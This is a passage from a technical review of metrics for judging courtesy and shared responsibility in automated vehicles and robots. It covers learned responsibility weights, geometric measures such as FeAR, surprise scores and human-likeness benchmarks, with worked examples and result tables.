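To test whether the learned limits were useful, Cosner and colleagues put them in a safety filter for a simulated car and made the car's controller reckless by adding 1 m/s² of acceleration. They ran this filter in 120 ten-second scenarios and compared it with one that assumes worst-case behavior from other drivers and one that splits responsibility equally.

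| | Worst case | Equal split | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule violations in held-out human driving | 43.99% | 8.13% | 9.51% |
| Safety violations in simulation | 0.83% | 2.50% | 0.83% |
| Time spent off the road | 1.48% | 0.59% | 0.54% |
| Distance covered (score) | 290 | 309 | 308 |

The learned filter was as safe as the worst-case one and let the car travel almost as far as the equal split did. But it was safer than the equal split by only two runs, with one unsafe run out of 120 compared with three.

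The first row is harder to reconcile with a model of how people share responsibility, because human drivers broke the learned limits slightly more often than the equal ones. The training method favours strict limits, which may explain part of this. Still, the result is not evidence that the learned shares describe human driving better than a 50–50 rule.

### Analysing crashes after the event

Cosner and colleagues also used the model to examine two collisions. For each car, they looked at the share of responsibility the model assigned and whether the car kept to its limit. This separates what was expected of a driver from what the driver did, as a measure of norm-following must.

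In one collision, a car was crossing a junction when another hit it from behind. For more than two seconds before the crash, the model assigned the rear car the larger share of responsibility. The rear car broke its limit badly several times, while the front car mostly stayed within its own. Cosner and colleagues concluded that the rear car was responsible.

The other collision was harder to judge. A car turned onto a road in front of another already driving along it. The model first assigned more responsibility to the turning car, but the shares evened out as that car entered the lane. Both cars broke their limits, but the car already on the road did so by much more just before the crash because it kept accelerating. Cosner and colleagues held that car ultimately culpable.

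This analysis is admittedly subjective, and others are possible. Someone who cared more about who created the danger than about who had the last chance to prevent the crash might blame the turning driver. The model gives responsibility shares for each moment, but it has no rule for weighing an early bad decision against a failure to brake two seconds later.

### One allocation for each situation

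The 2024 model by Remy and colleagues outputs a single allocation of responsibility for each situation. They first tested it on artificial data, generating controls from known weights and adding noise. It recovered the weights for both two and six agents.

They then trained the model on different parts of the lane-swapping data. In one part, a faster car starts behind and overtakes before changing lanes. The model learned a higher $\gamma$, and so a lower responsibility, for the faster car. This matches the recordings, in which the slower driver usually gave way. Training on the whole dataset gave a similar result because the faster car often overtook there too.

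This seems to conflict with the Boston model, in which the car behind has more responsibility. Both patterns could be accurate, since the manoeuvres are different. But a developer who applied the shares learned in the simulator to ordinary following would get a car that expects slower traffic to make room for it. The simulator data also show only that slower drivers gave way, not whether they resented it.

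The model failed when both cars started side by side at the same speed. Sometimes one driver went first and sometimes the other, and the model learned that the two were always equally responsible.

In the two-car example, suppose the weights are (0.8, 0.2) in half of the recordings and (0.2, 0.8) in the other half. A model that must use one allocation for all the recordings minimises its squared error at (0.5, 0.5). It then predicts that each car gives up 1.5 m/s², although in every recording one car gave up 0.6 and the other 2.4. An automated car that copied this average would half-yield every time, which no driver in the data did, and the other driver would have to guess what it would do next.

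### A distribution over allocations

The 2026 model by Remy and colleagues addresses this by producing a probability distribution over allocations. It uses a conditional variational autoencoder, a neural network that combines a description of the scene with a random draw to produce a set of weights. One draw might give weights of (0.8, 0.2) and the next (0.2, 0.8). Each set goes through the safety filter, and training adjusts the network until the resulting controls match the recorded ones.

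The new model also handles larger groups better. The earlier approach covered only the pair of cars in most danger, whereas this one applies a safety constraint to every pair. It uses the previous three seconds of movement for up to six cars, and its weights no longer have to add up to 1.

Remy and colleagues tested the model on artificial data in which two agents approach each other in a corridor. The true distribution had two peaks, with a 50% chance of an allocation such as (0.8, 0.2) and a 50% chance of the reverse. The model recovered both peaks, which the 2024 model could not have done, and the accelerations they produced. But the researchers generated the data with the same filter and knew the desired controls exactly, whereas neither is certain with human drivers.

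For the test on real traffic, Remy and colleagues used five minutes of drone recordings of one junction. The recordings come from a collection described in *INTERACTION Dataset* (2019), which covers merges, roundabouts and junctions in places with different driving cultures. At ten frames per second, they gave 30,000 data points, or about ten cars in each of 3,000 frames. A car's position hardly changes in a tenth of a second, so there are far fewer than 30,000 separate encounters.

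Remy and colleagues assumed that every driver wanted to travel at 10 m/s, the highest speed in the scene, which cars reached as they left the junction. This assumption is crude because drivers at a junction slow well below that speed for stop lines and tight turns, even on an empty road. If another car is near enough for the safety constraint to bind, the model can wrongly attribute this slowing to deference. They plan to add road layout and signs, which should help.

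### Good predictions from uniform shares

Remy and colleagues could not check $\gamma$ directly, so they checked how well a model using it predicted where cars would be over the next second. They compared five versions of the model, which differ in the values $\gamma$ can take. They also tested a network that predicts controls directly, without responsibility or a filter, and a baseline in which every driver follows the assumed desired control. They counted a prediction as a miss if it was ever more than 1 metre off.

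| Method | Average error (m) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction of controls | 0.140 | 1.27% |
| Responsibility, weights add up to 1 | 0.178 | 10.1% |
| Responsibility, no negative weights | 0.185 | 9.80% |
| Responsibility, weights between −1 and 1 | 0.209 | 8.83% |
| Responsibility, slightly negative weights allowed | 0.216 | 8.74% |
| Responsibility, any weights | 0.221 | 9.31% |
| Desired control only | 0.406 | 49.3% |

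All five responsibility models have about half the average error of the desired-control baseline, or less. The learned shares may explain this improvement. Direct prediction is more accurate still, by 4 to 8 centimetres, but the responsibility models may be worth the extra error because people can interpret them.

However, the two responsibility models with the lowest average error had learned nothing about who was responsible. One gave every car the same weight, $1/N$, in every scene, and the other gave every car a weight of 0. Remy and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which most cars moved at a nearly constant speed.

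The term that discourages large controls shows how a model can predict well in this way. For a single car with no conflict, the filter minimises

$$\gamma \, \|u - u^{des}\|^2 + \beta \, \|u\|^2, \quad \text{which gives} \quad u = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + \beta} \, u^{des}$$

When $\gamma$ is 0, the predicted acceleration is zero, whatever the driver is assumed to want. The model that gave every car a weight of 0 therefore predicted that cars keep the same speed unless they are about to get too close. That prediction is good for a second of ordinary traffic and does not depend on a theory of responsibility.

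Under the same formula, $\gamma$ can be low even when there is nobody to give way to. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, as in the 2024 study, and a driver on an empty road accelerates at 1 m/s² when the analyst assumed 2 m/s². The best-fitting $\gamma$ is 0.1, which looks like a high degree of responsibility, but the driver only accelerated more gently than the analyst expected.

Average error thus favored models that predicted the typical moment, much as a measure that always outputs 7 can have a small error against human ratings. The miss rate was more informative because it counts the unusual moments when somebody brakes or accelerates hard, which is when differences in responsibility should matter. The two uniform models had the highest miss rates for this reason, but the gap was small (9.8% to 10.1%, against 8.7% to 9.3% for the other models). A lower miss rate also does not show that the weights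 are right, since a model could predict hard braking correctly and attribute it to the wrong cause.

Remy and colleagues examined the weights in one encounter between three cars. A blue car had arrived first and was leaving the junction, while a red car waited for it and a green car was just arriving. The blue car kept a high $\gamma$ throughout, so the model assigned it little responsibility. As the green car approached, its $\gamma$ tended to fall below the red car's, which fits the convention that the last to arrive waits. Early on, the distribution for these two cars had two peaks, as it should when it is not yet clear whether the green car will slow down.

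These results are plausible, but the researchers chose the case and judged it by their own intuition. A stronger test would be to show people many such encounters, ask them who gave way and by how much, and compare their answers with the model's estimates. Repeating the analysis with a different desired speed, such as 8 m/s, would show whether the drivers' ranking stays the same.

### Whether responsibility avoids the problem of motives

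The objections that Remy and colleagues raise against social value orientation partly apply to their own method. It needs less information, since a desired acceleration is simpler than a full account of what a driver values, but it still infers a hidden quantity from behaviour using an assumed model of the driver. In that model, all the drivers in a scene act as if they had jointly solved an optimisation problem to stay safe while departing as little as possible from their desired accelerations.

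Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study this kind of risk for methods that infer preferences. They note that human behaviour is much more complex than the standard models of it, which may cause systematic errors, and work out how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error exceeds a chosen limit. Nobody seems to have done the same for responsibility weights, but the example above, in which an error of 1 m/s² doubled a driver's share, suggests it would be worth doing.

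Drivers who make mistakes are a problem for both approaches. A driver who never saw the other car keeps to their desired control, so the weighted filter gives them a high $\gamma$. This correctly describes their behavior, because they contributed nothing to safety, but it is badly wrong as a statement of what drivers are entitled to do. A model trained on enough such recordings would learn that inattentive drivers have priority.

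### Shares chosen by engineers

Other researchers set responsibility shares themselves and use them to coordinate machines. *Responsibility-associated Multi-agent Collision Avoidance with Social Preferences* (2022) derives the shares from social value orientations assigned to the agents. *Non Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility* (2025) uses one adjustable number to divide responsibility for safety between a person and a robot, and suggests the person could take on more when the robot cannot find a safe move.

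In *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026), an optimiser chooses the shares so that every robot can meet its own safety rule. In one test with five robots, equal shares left at least one robot without a valid move at 45% of time steps, and the optimiser reduced this to 0.3%. *Who Bears the Burden?* (2026) instead chooses shares for the welfare of the whole group, in tasks ranging from driving to managing buildings' energy use.

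These shares can work very well technically and still violate a social norm. For example, the best allocation for a fleet might have the most agile robot do all the dodging, while people in a corridor expect whoever is carrying a heavy load to have priority. Remy and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier collision-avoidance method, whose shares reflect the agents' convenience rather than social norms.

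### Scoring an automated car

A developer could turn learned shares into a score by training the model on human drivers, placing an automated car in the same situations, and inferring its $\gamma$ from how it moves. A car whose $\gamma$ was far higher than people's would be leaving too much responsibility to others. Remy and colleagues suggest measuring the social acceptability of a driving policy as one use of their method, and the 2026 paper lists studying existing human and robot policies as future work.

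The developer should score the car by how common its behaviour is among people in the same situation, rather than by its distance from the human mean. If human weights cluster around 0.2 and 0.8, a car at 0.5 matches the average but behaves unlike almost everyone.

The assumed desired control also matters. As with social value orientation, a car tuned for its passengers' comfort can look considerate. Here, this happens because the analyst assumes that the car's desired acceleration is as brisk as a human driver's.

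The developer of an automated car can find the car's desired control without guessing by rerunning its planning software with the other car removed from the scene. Nobody can do this for the human drivers who provide the standard, so the comparison would still depend on an assumption about what they wanted. *Responsibility and Engagement* (2025) computes responsibility from movement instead of learning it from human data.

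## Who resolved the conflict: responsibility computed from movement

When a robot and a pedestrian head straight for each other and only one steps aside, many standard scores are the same regardless of which one it was. *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot* (Wenzel and Probst, 2025) showed this by simulating a robot and a person on a collision course from 20 metres apart, letting only one of them give way, and computing ten common measures. The average clearance was 1.18 metres and the shortest time to collision was 3.63 seconds in both cases. The scores for smooth motion did differ, but they were better for the robot that didn't give way, because it never had to turn or brake.

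People make the problem worse by adapting quickly to an uncooperative robot, which keeps collisions rare. Two newer measures use geometry alone to determine who adapted, without fitting anything to human data.

### Predicted distance and conflict potential

Malte Probst, Raphael Wenzel and Monica Dasi of the Honda Research Institute Europe developed the first of these in *Responsibility and Engagement*. It starts from the predicted distance of closest encounter, which is how near two agents would come if both kept their present speed and direction. With $\mathbf{r}$ for the position of one agent relative to the other and $\mathbf{v}$ for their relative velocity, this is

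$$\text{pDCE} = \frac{|\mathbf{r} \times \mathbf{v}|}{|\mathbf{v}|}$$

Suppose a person is 10 metres ahead of a robot and 0.4 metres to one side, and each is moving towards the other at 1 m/s. The relative position is (10, 0.4) and the relative velocity is (−2, 0), so

$$\text{pDCE} = \frac{|10 \times 0 - 0.4 \times (-2)|}{2} = 0.4 \text{ m}$$

The conflict potential compares this distance with the space the two agents take up, treating them as circles with radii $r_1$ and $r_2$:

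$$\text{CP} = \max\left(0, \; 1 - \frac{\text{pDCE}}{r_1 + r_2}\right)$$

With radii of 0.5 metres, the conflict potential is 1 − 0.4/1, or 0.6. It would be 1 if the agents were heading for each other's centres, and 0 if they were going to miss each other.

Two people walking towards each other from 100 metres apart also have a conflict potential of 1, although neither has a reason to react yet. Probst and colleagues therefore multiply the conflict potential by a weight that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the 12 seconds before the closest encounter. In the example, that encounter is 5 seconds away, so the weight is 7/12 and the conflict is 0.6 × 7/12 = 0.35.

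### Dividing the credit

An agent's contribution at each moment is the difference between the actual conflict, $C$, and what it would have been had that agent kept its velocity from the moment before:

$$\text{CC}_i(t) = C(t) - C_{i,\,\text{no change}}(t)$$

If the robot in the example veers away from the person at just 2 cm/s, the predicted distance grows from 0.4 to 0.5 metres. The conflict potential falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the robot's contribution is −0.1 × 7/12, or about −0.06.

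Reductions like this count towards the agent's responsibility, $R$, and increases count towards its engagement, $E$. The formulas add up each kind over the encounter and divide by the total conflict that arose:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{C_{\text{total}}} \int \text{CC}_i^-(t)\, dt, \qquad E_i = \frac{1}{C_{\text{total}}} \int \text{CC}_i^+(t)\, dt$$

Here $\text{CC}_i^-$ is the size of a reduction and $\text{CC}_i^+$ the size of an increase. When two people keep walking towards each other, the conflict grows because time passes, not because of anything either person changes, so the method treats time as a third party with its own shares. The method also assigns time the responsibility for any conflict that remains when the agents meet. If neither gives way and they collide, time's responsibility is 100%.

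### Simulated encounters

Probst and colleagues tested the measures entirely in simulation. Their responsive agents followed a social force model, in which walkers move as if pulled toward their goals and pushed away from other people. The unresponsive agents kept a fixed speed and heading.

In head-on meetings, an agent that did all the avoiding got 100% of the responsibility, and two responsive agents got 50% each. When two responsive agents crossed at right angles, the robot mainly swerved, while the simulated person swerved less but also slowed down. The robot's share was 44% and the person's was 56%, so the measure can compare a swerve with a change of speed.

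Another test sent the robot towards two people, Alice and Bob, by three routes.

| Robot's route | Responsibility towards Alice | Responsibility towards Bob | Engagement with Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of both | 57% | No conflict | None |
| Between them | 41% | 25% | 56% |
| Right of both | 49% | 61% | 20% |

The robot's average responsibility was 57% on the left, 55% on the right and 33% through the middle, which matches the researchers' ranking of the routes. The left and right routes differ by only two percentage points, and engagement separates them more clearly. On the right-hand route, the robot turned towards Bob while avoiding Alice.

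The largest test sent three kinds of robot across a 10-metre square containing 20 simulated people, with 50 runs for each kind.

| Robot | Median responsibility | Median engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | 0% | 0% |
| Short-sighted (senses 1 metre ahead) | about 3% | about 1% |
| Foresighted | about 33% | about 23% |

The responsibility scores rank the robots in a sensible order. Engagement rises as well, because a robot that manoeuvres more will sometimes turn towards one person while avoiding another. The foresighted robot scored similarly to the simulated people, but both ran the same social force model. The 33% therefore describes how that model behaves in a crowd, and a real crowd could be quite different.

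### The same share in a head-on meeting and an overtaking

The overtaking test shows why these percentages alone can't establish whether an agent behaved well. Alice walks at 0.5 m/s and the robot comes up behind her at 1 m/s. If only one of them moves aside, that one gets 100% of the responsibility and the other gets 0%. A head-on meeting gives the same numbers, but people would judge the behaviour differently.

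| Who moves aside | Head-on meeting | Robot overtaking Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Only the robot (Alice 0%) | Alice is inconsiderate | Alice has done nothing wrong |
| Only Alice (robot 0%) | The robot is inconsiderate | The robot nearly ran her over from behind |

Probst and colleagues write that responsibility "does not entail any direct normative interpretation" and that a walker cannot be expected to notice a robot behind her.

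Intermediate values are just as hard to interpret. When both agents were responsive, the robot got 64% of the responsibility for the overtaking and Alice got 35%. The robot's share was more than its 50% in the head-on meeting, but Alice still did about a third of the avoiding, even though she could not see the robot. The simulation allows this because its walkers react to what is behind them.

To reach a verdict, a developer would also need to know the share that people expect in that kind of encounter:

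$$\text{shortfall} = R_{\text{expected}} - R_{\text{robot}}$$

If people expect the robot to resolve all of the conflict when it overtakes and half of it in a head-on meeting, then its 64% share when overtaking is 36 points too low and its 50% share in a head-on meeting is exactly right. Both expectations are guesses, however, and the trajectories can't confirm them.

Interpreting engagement requires the same context. In a simulated game of catch, the chaser was responsible for 90% of the escalation, as the game requires. Alice's engagement would also rise if she slowed down to look in a shop window just as the robot was going around her, although few people would call that rude.

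### Constant velocity as the reference behaviour

Like the weights fitted to recorded driving, both shares depend on an assumed reference behaviour. Probst and colleagues assume an agent on its own would have kept its current velocity. This is simpler than guessing each driver's desired acceleration, but it can be wrong. Someone following a bend in a corridor, for example, changes direction continually, and the formula treats each change as a response to the other person. The researchers say this is why the measures work best in open spaces.

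The choice is also a moral one, because the method treats the reference behaviour as neutral and gives every agent the right to continue with it. That is reasonable for Alice, but the robot coming up behind her gets the same right.

The measure gives no credit for some considerate behaviour. Suppose the person in the first example sees the robot coming and stops to let it choose a side. The relative velocity changes from (−2, 0) to (−1, 0), but the predicted distance is still 0.4 metres, so the conflict potential stays at 0.6. If the robot then steers round the person, it gets 100% of the responsibility, just as if the person had kept walking. Slowing down does count when paths cross at an angle, but the measure can miss it in a narrow corridor, where waiting is often polite.

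The time weighting also gives more responsibility to whoever reacts later. Suppose the robot halves a conflict potential of 1 when the closest encounter is 10 seconds away, and the person removes the other half when it is 2 seconds away. The weights are 1/6 and 5/6, so the robot gets 17% of the responsibility and the person gets 83%. Probst and colleagues acknowledge this effect and suggest anchoring the weight to the end of the conflict instead. Under the current weighting, a robot trained to maximise its share could learn to wait until the last moment and then swerve.

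### Feasible action space reduction

A different approach is to ask how far one agent's move limits another's options. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, call their version FeAR. It compares an agent's actual move with a *move de rigueur*, the move that people would expect of it in that situation. If $V_j(a_i)$ is the number of safe moves left to agent $j$ after agent $i$'s actual move, and $V_j(\mu_i)$ is the number there would have been after the expected one, then

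$$\text{FeAR}_{i,j} = \frac{V_j(\mu_i) - V_j(a_i)}{V_j(\mu_i)}$$

The full version adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero and limits the result to between −1 and 1. A positive value means $i$ was "assertive" and left $j$ with fewer options than expected, while a negative value means $i$ was "courteous". A high score is therefore usually bad, unlike in the Honda measure, where high responsibility usually means an agent helped.

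In the simplest example, two agents share a lane divided into squares. The front agent would have six safe moves if the rear agent stayed put, as expected. The rear agent moves one square forward, which leaves five. The rear agent's FeAR is (6 − 5)/6, or 0.17, so it was slightly assertive.

Now suppose the norm on this lane is to keep moving at two squares per turn. If the rear agent had done so, the front agent would have had only four safe moves. The same one-square advance now scores (4 − 5)/4, or −0.25, which counts as courteous. If the expected move is one square, the score is zero. The scores differ only because the analyst put a different norm into the formula for the same movement.

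In *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) extended FeAR to free movement. They divide the accelerations available to an agent into small blocks, mark a block as safe if no acceleration in it leads to a collision, and add up the area of the safe blocks. In one example, a robot makes a U-turn across a pedestrian's path and the pedestrian slows down. If both were expected to keep a constant velocity, the robot's FeAR towards the pedestrian is 0.3, because it removed 30% of the pedestrian's safe options. The pedestrian's FeAR towards the robot is −0.1.

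Unlike the Honda measure, this one does not depend on how the affected person reacts. A robot that cuts someone off gets the same score whether or not that person jumps clear. However, the calculation assumes that everyone has the same range of possible moves, so a visitor on crutches would count as having options she does not have.

FeAR can handle the overtaking case only if someone supplies the right norm. If the expected move is to keep a constant velocity, a robot that drives towards Alice at a steady speed scores zero because it is making the expected move. If the expected move is to go round her, driving straight on removes some of her safe options, so the score is positive. George and colleagues describe finding acceptable expected moves for real situations as an open challenge that will require several disciplines.

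The score can also fail when several agents restrict someone together. If two people rush at a third from opposite sides, each can score zero, because the third would have had no safe move even if either one had stayed put. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by also computing the score for groups. In its example of a robot crossing the path of seven pedestrians, the robot restricted three of them according to the individual scores and all seven according to the group scores. However, the expected move for everyone in this example was to stand still, so a pedestrian who was just walking had already departed from it.

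None of the three papers compares FeAR with people's judgements of who was responsible. They rely on worked cases and on whether the results seem intuitive, and one result seems counterintuitive. When two paths cross, an agent that speeds up can score as courteous (−0.2) because it clears the crossing sooner, while one that slows down can score as assertive (0.1) because it stays in the way. George and colleagues note that people tend to blame whoever speeds up. The score and people's judgement may both be right, since FeAR measures only causation, and blame also depends on what someone knew and intended. But a developer who used the score to train a robot to be courteous could teach it to speed up in front of people who would resent it.

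### What people do and what they expect

To give their numbers a normative meaning, Probst and colleagues plan to compute responsibility and engagement for recorded encounters between people, which would give a descriptive norm. They then plan to run user studies on the levels people expect, which could give an injunctive norm.

Research on pedestrians suggests that splitting the avoidance equally is the wrong default for some head-on meetings. Gregorj, Yücel and colleagues (2025), in *Ecological data reveal imbalances in human–human collision avoidance*, analysed 609 encounters in an underground street in Osaka, each between someone walking alone and a pair coming the other way. They measured how far each walker strayed from a straight path at constant speed. The person walking alone did most of the avoiding, and strayed further when the pair were deep in conversation. A robot that did only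 half of the avoiding with such a pair would do less than a person usually does.

Gregorj and colleagues also examined stretches where nobody else was within 4 metres. Walkers strayed from a straight line even then, and pairs strayed more if they were interacting. These stretches can be used to check the constant-velocity assumption, since wandering on an empty path should not count as avoidance. The study is limited as a standard for robots because it measures deviation rather than the Honda shares, leaves out overtaking, and does not show whether people walking alone mind giving way.

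Researchers have since begun to compute responsibility in encounters between robots and real people. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compares ways for a robot to signal its intentions through its movement in a hallway. In an exploratory analysis, a robot that signalled which side it would pass on took a larger share of the avoidance than one that signalled its destination or gave no signal, which shows that the share can distinguish between strategies outside a simulation. However, the analysis used the share to indicate how early the robot's intentions became clear, rather than to find out how much people think a robot should contribute.

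No published study yet seems to have done everything the Honda researchers proposed. The first step should not be difficult, because the Osaka trajectories are public and so is the code for the measures, in HRI-EU's *Human Robot Interaction (HRI) Metrics*. The second step is to show people encounters, or put them in some, and ask what the robot should have done. Researchers would need to ask about overtaking and head-on meetings separately, because an expected share averaged over the two would be too low for a robot coming from behind and too high for one meeting people head-on.

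## Surprise: how far behaviour departs from what road users expect

The geometric measures of responsibility require someone to specify the share of avoidance that people expect. Surprise measures instead use recorded traffic to estimate what people expect. A model learns from human trajectories what road users usually do next, and a vehicle scores badly when it does something to which the model assigned a low probability.

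Measures of surprise are based on the idea that a well-behaved vehicle is one that other road users can predict. Driving schools teach learners to drive predictably for the same reason. In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023) developed numerical measures of surprise at Waymo and proposed using them to evaluate both human and automated drivers.

### From trajectories to probabilities

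Their model takes in the lanes, stop lines, traffic lights and recent movements of nearby road users. It outputs several possible paths for a vehicle, each with a probability, such as 70% for going straight on and 30% for turning right. For each path, it also gives a spread of likely positions, which gets wider the further ahead it predicts. Combining these spreads gives a probability distribution for where the vehicle will be at any moment. Nobody has to label the training data, because each recording shows what the driver did next.

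To compute surprise, the researchers take a forecast from a second or two ago and compare it with what has happened since. The simplest formula is surprisal, where $P(x)$ is the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome $x$:

$$S(x) = -\log P(x)$$

Suppose a car in the next lane can stay there, slow down or move over in front of another driver. With its indicator off, the probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. With its indicator on, they are 0.48, 0.04 and 0.48, since the driver may have forgotten to cancel it. Using natural logarithms, the scores are:

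| Manoeuvre | Surprisal, indicator off | Surprisal, indicator on | Residual Information, off | Residual Information, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow down | 2.53 | 3.22 | 2.42 | 2.48 |
| Move over | 3.91 | 0.73 | 3.81 | 0 |

Indicating makes the lane change far less surprising, but its surprisal is still 0.73, even though no other manoeuvre was more likely. The car therefore gets a worse score merely because the situation was uncertain. Another problem is that positions on a road are continuous, so the analyst has to divide the road into cells to calculate surprisal. The size of the cells is arbitrary, but the score grows without limit as they shrink.

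Residual Information, which Dinparastdjadid and colleagues devised, solves both problems by comparing the outcome with the most likely one:

$$h_r(x) = \log \frac{\max_{x'} P(x')}{P(x)}$$

Residual Information always gives the most likely outcome a score of 0, and the size of very small cells cancels out of the ratio. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which people rated their own surprise and the most expected outcome surprised nobody. However, a different formula, $\log_2(1 + \max P - P(x))$, fitted those ratings best. With the indicator off, that formula gives nearly equal scores for slowing down (0.86) and moving over (0.91), while Residual Information gives clearly different ones (2.42 and 3.81). The ratings therefore support the new measure's zero point better than its scale.

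### Surprise as a change of forecast

A car that has just braked hard is still close to where the forecast put it, but its likely position a second from now has changed a lot. Two further measures pick this up sooner by comparing an old and a new forecast of the same future moment. Bayesian surprise adds up the change over all outcomes:

$$D = \sum_x P_{new}(x) \log \frac{P_{new}(x)}{P_{old}(x)}$$

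Suppose the car with its indicator off swerves towards the line, and the forecast changes to 0.10 for staying, 0.08 for slowing and 0.82 for moving over. Bayesian surprise is then 2.83. If the car with its indicator on starts to drift across, and the forecast becomes 0.02, 0.02 and 0.96, Bayesian surprise is 0.59. It is lower but still above zero, even though the driver did what the indicator suggested.

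The researchers' second new measure, Antithesis, uses the same sum but includes only outcomes that became more likely and were unexpected beforehand. An outcome counts as unexpected if its old log-probability was below the average for that forecast. The swerving car scores 3.05 and the indicating car scores 0.

Dinparastdjadid and colleagues demonstrated the four measures on two events that Waymo vehicles had recorded. In one, a car suddenly cut in front of another, and in the other, a car stopped abruptly halfway through a right turn. Antithesis peaked in both events and was zero more often than Bayesian surprise, as the researchers had intended. Comparing against an older forecast made the peaks higher and earlier, while changing how far ahead the forecasts extended had no consistent effect. Scores for two vehicles are therefore comparable only if they are computed with the same settings.

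This is more a demonstration than a test. The researchers picked both events because they were startling, so the results provide little evidence about false alarms in ordinary driving, and nobody asked the drivers involved how surprised they were. The measures also need a filter for relevance, which the paper leaves for later, because a driver may be surprised by a car stopping on a parallel road even though it doesn't affect them.

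### Proposals for automated vehicles

In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose adding predictability to the safety evidence for driverless vehicles. Several of them work at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics. The paper converts surprisal into the probability that a movement drawn from the reference model would be at least as surprising as the vehicle's own, which is easier to interpret than a logarithm. For the car without an indicator, this probability is 1 for staying, 0.10 for slowing and 0.02 for moving over.

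They also score how clear a vehicle's intention is to an observer. With $H$ for the entropy (the uncertainty) of the observer's beliefs and $|G|$ for the number of possible goals, the score is

$$S_{intent} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log |G|}$$

In the lane-change example, intent clarity is 0.66 with the indicator off and 0.24 with it on. The car about to cut in without warning scores better because observers confidently expect the wrong manoeuvre. Shinde and colleagues guard against this by separately requiring that the correct intention become clear early enough for others to respond.

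Two more checks cover whether a vehicle's signals match its movements and how often it jerks without an explanation. Braking sharply for a pedestrian does not count against the vehicle, even if other drivers could not see the pedestrian. The worst of the four results determines the overall grade. Under this method, a departure from the reference needs explaining but is not automatically unsafe. Human data may also contain unsafe habits.

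Surprise also helps determine how fast an automated car should react. According to *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a reference model with a fixed reaction time braked later than human drivers did in real near misses. Newer models respond once enough evidence of a conflict has built up. Waymo uses one of these as a benchmark of human collision avoidance, but it does not cover courtesy.

*Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (Ding, Veer and colleagues, 2025) tests a similarly named measure of how interactive a scene is, using more human data. The researchers change one vehicle's movements and compute how much the forecasts for everyone else shift. Five people each compared 1,000 pairs of scenes and chose the more interactive one in each, and the researchers trained a model on their choices. The best version of the measure had a rank correlation of about 0.83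 with that model, while simple rules such as smallest distance stayed below 0.3. The annotators did not judge which driving was better, so the result does not show that surprising behaviour is bad.

### Human-likeness as a score

Researchers more often score automated drivers on human-likeness. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the metrics of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge as widely used for this. Waymo designed the challenge to test simulated traffic. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains that the challenge's metrics cover how vehicles move, how they interact and whether they keep to the road layout.

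The calculation is the reverse of the one for surprise. It simulates each scene 32 times and works out how probable the recorded human behaviour is, given the simulated behaviour. Suppose people at a certain merge go first half the time and yield half the time. A car that always yields there is never surprising, but it scores low on human-likeness whenever the recorded driver went first.

In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse tested the score with an imaginary perfect driver. She took the recorded human trajectories from 5,000 scenes and removed only the collisions and departures from the road. The result scored 0.72, which would have placed it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. It lost marks for not reproducing the collisions in 4.2% of the recorded trajectories and the departures in 16.3%, most of which Cornelisse attributes to labelling errors. Collisions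 and departures make up half of the total score.

*Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) likewise notes that a model that never crashes may score lower, because the metric rewards matching the recorded collision frequency. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) reports that the 2025 version of the score also covers traffic-light violations. A driver that never runs a red light could therefore score lower in scenes where the recorded driver ran one.

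Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) compared human-likeness with safety directly in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They trained driving programs by self-play, in which copies of one program control all the cars and are rewarded for reaching their destinations without crashing. Some versions also had to stay close to a model of human driving. The researchers compared these with a program that mainly imitates people, in simulations where the other road users replay recorded movements.

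| Training | Human-likeness | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 0.680 | 2.1% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving | 0.725 | 0.7% |
| Imitation of 52 days of human driving | 0.755 | 1.6% |

The most human-like program caused more than twice as many collisions as the second most human-like. Human data still clearly helped the self-play programs. In the videos, the version given 30 minutes of human data kept longer gaps, avoided cutting in and yielded at junctions. Human-likeness can be a poor way to rank programs that already drive fairly normally, even if it helps keep a program from driving strangely.

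### From usual to acceptable

Surprise and human-likeness both measure distance from a descriptive norm, what people usually do, and people do not always approve of what is usual. Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, show how much rule-breaking such a yardstick would absorb. They scored vehicles in Waymo's recordings on two rules:

$$RC_{dist} = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{distance covered in 3 s}}\right), \qquad RC_{speed} = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{limit}}{\text{speed}}\right)$$

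A car travelling at 10 m/s with a gap of 24 metres scores 0.8 for distance, and a car doing 50 mph in a 40 mph zone scores 0.8 for speed. The averages were 0.867 for distance and 0.967 for speed. Just over half of drivers strictly kept the three-second gap, and drivers strictly kept to the speed limit a little over 60% of the time. Serious violations were rare. Almost every speed score was above 0.75, the score for driving a third over the limit.

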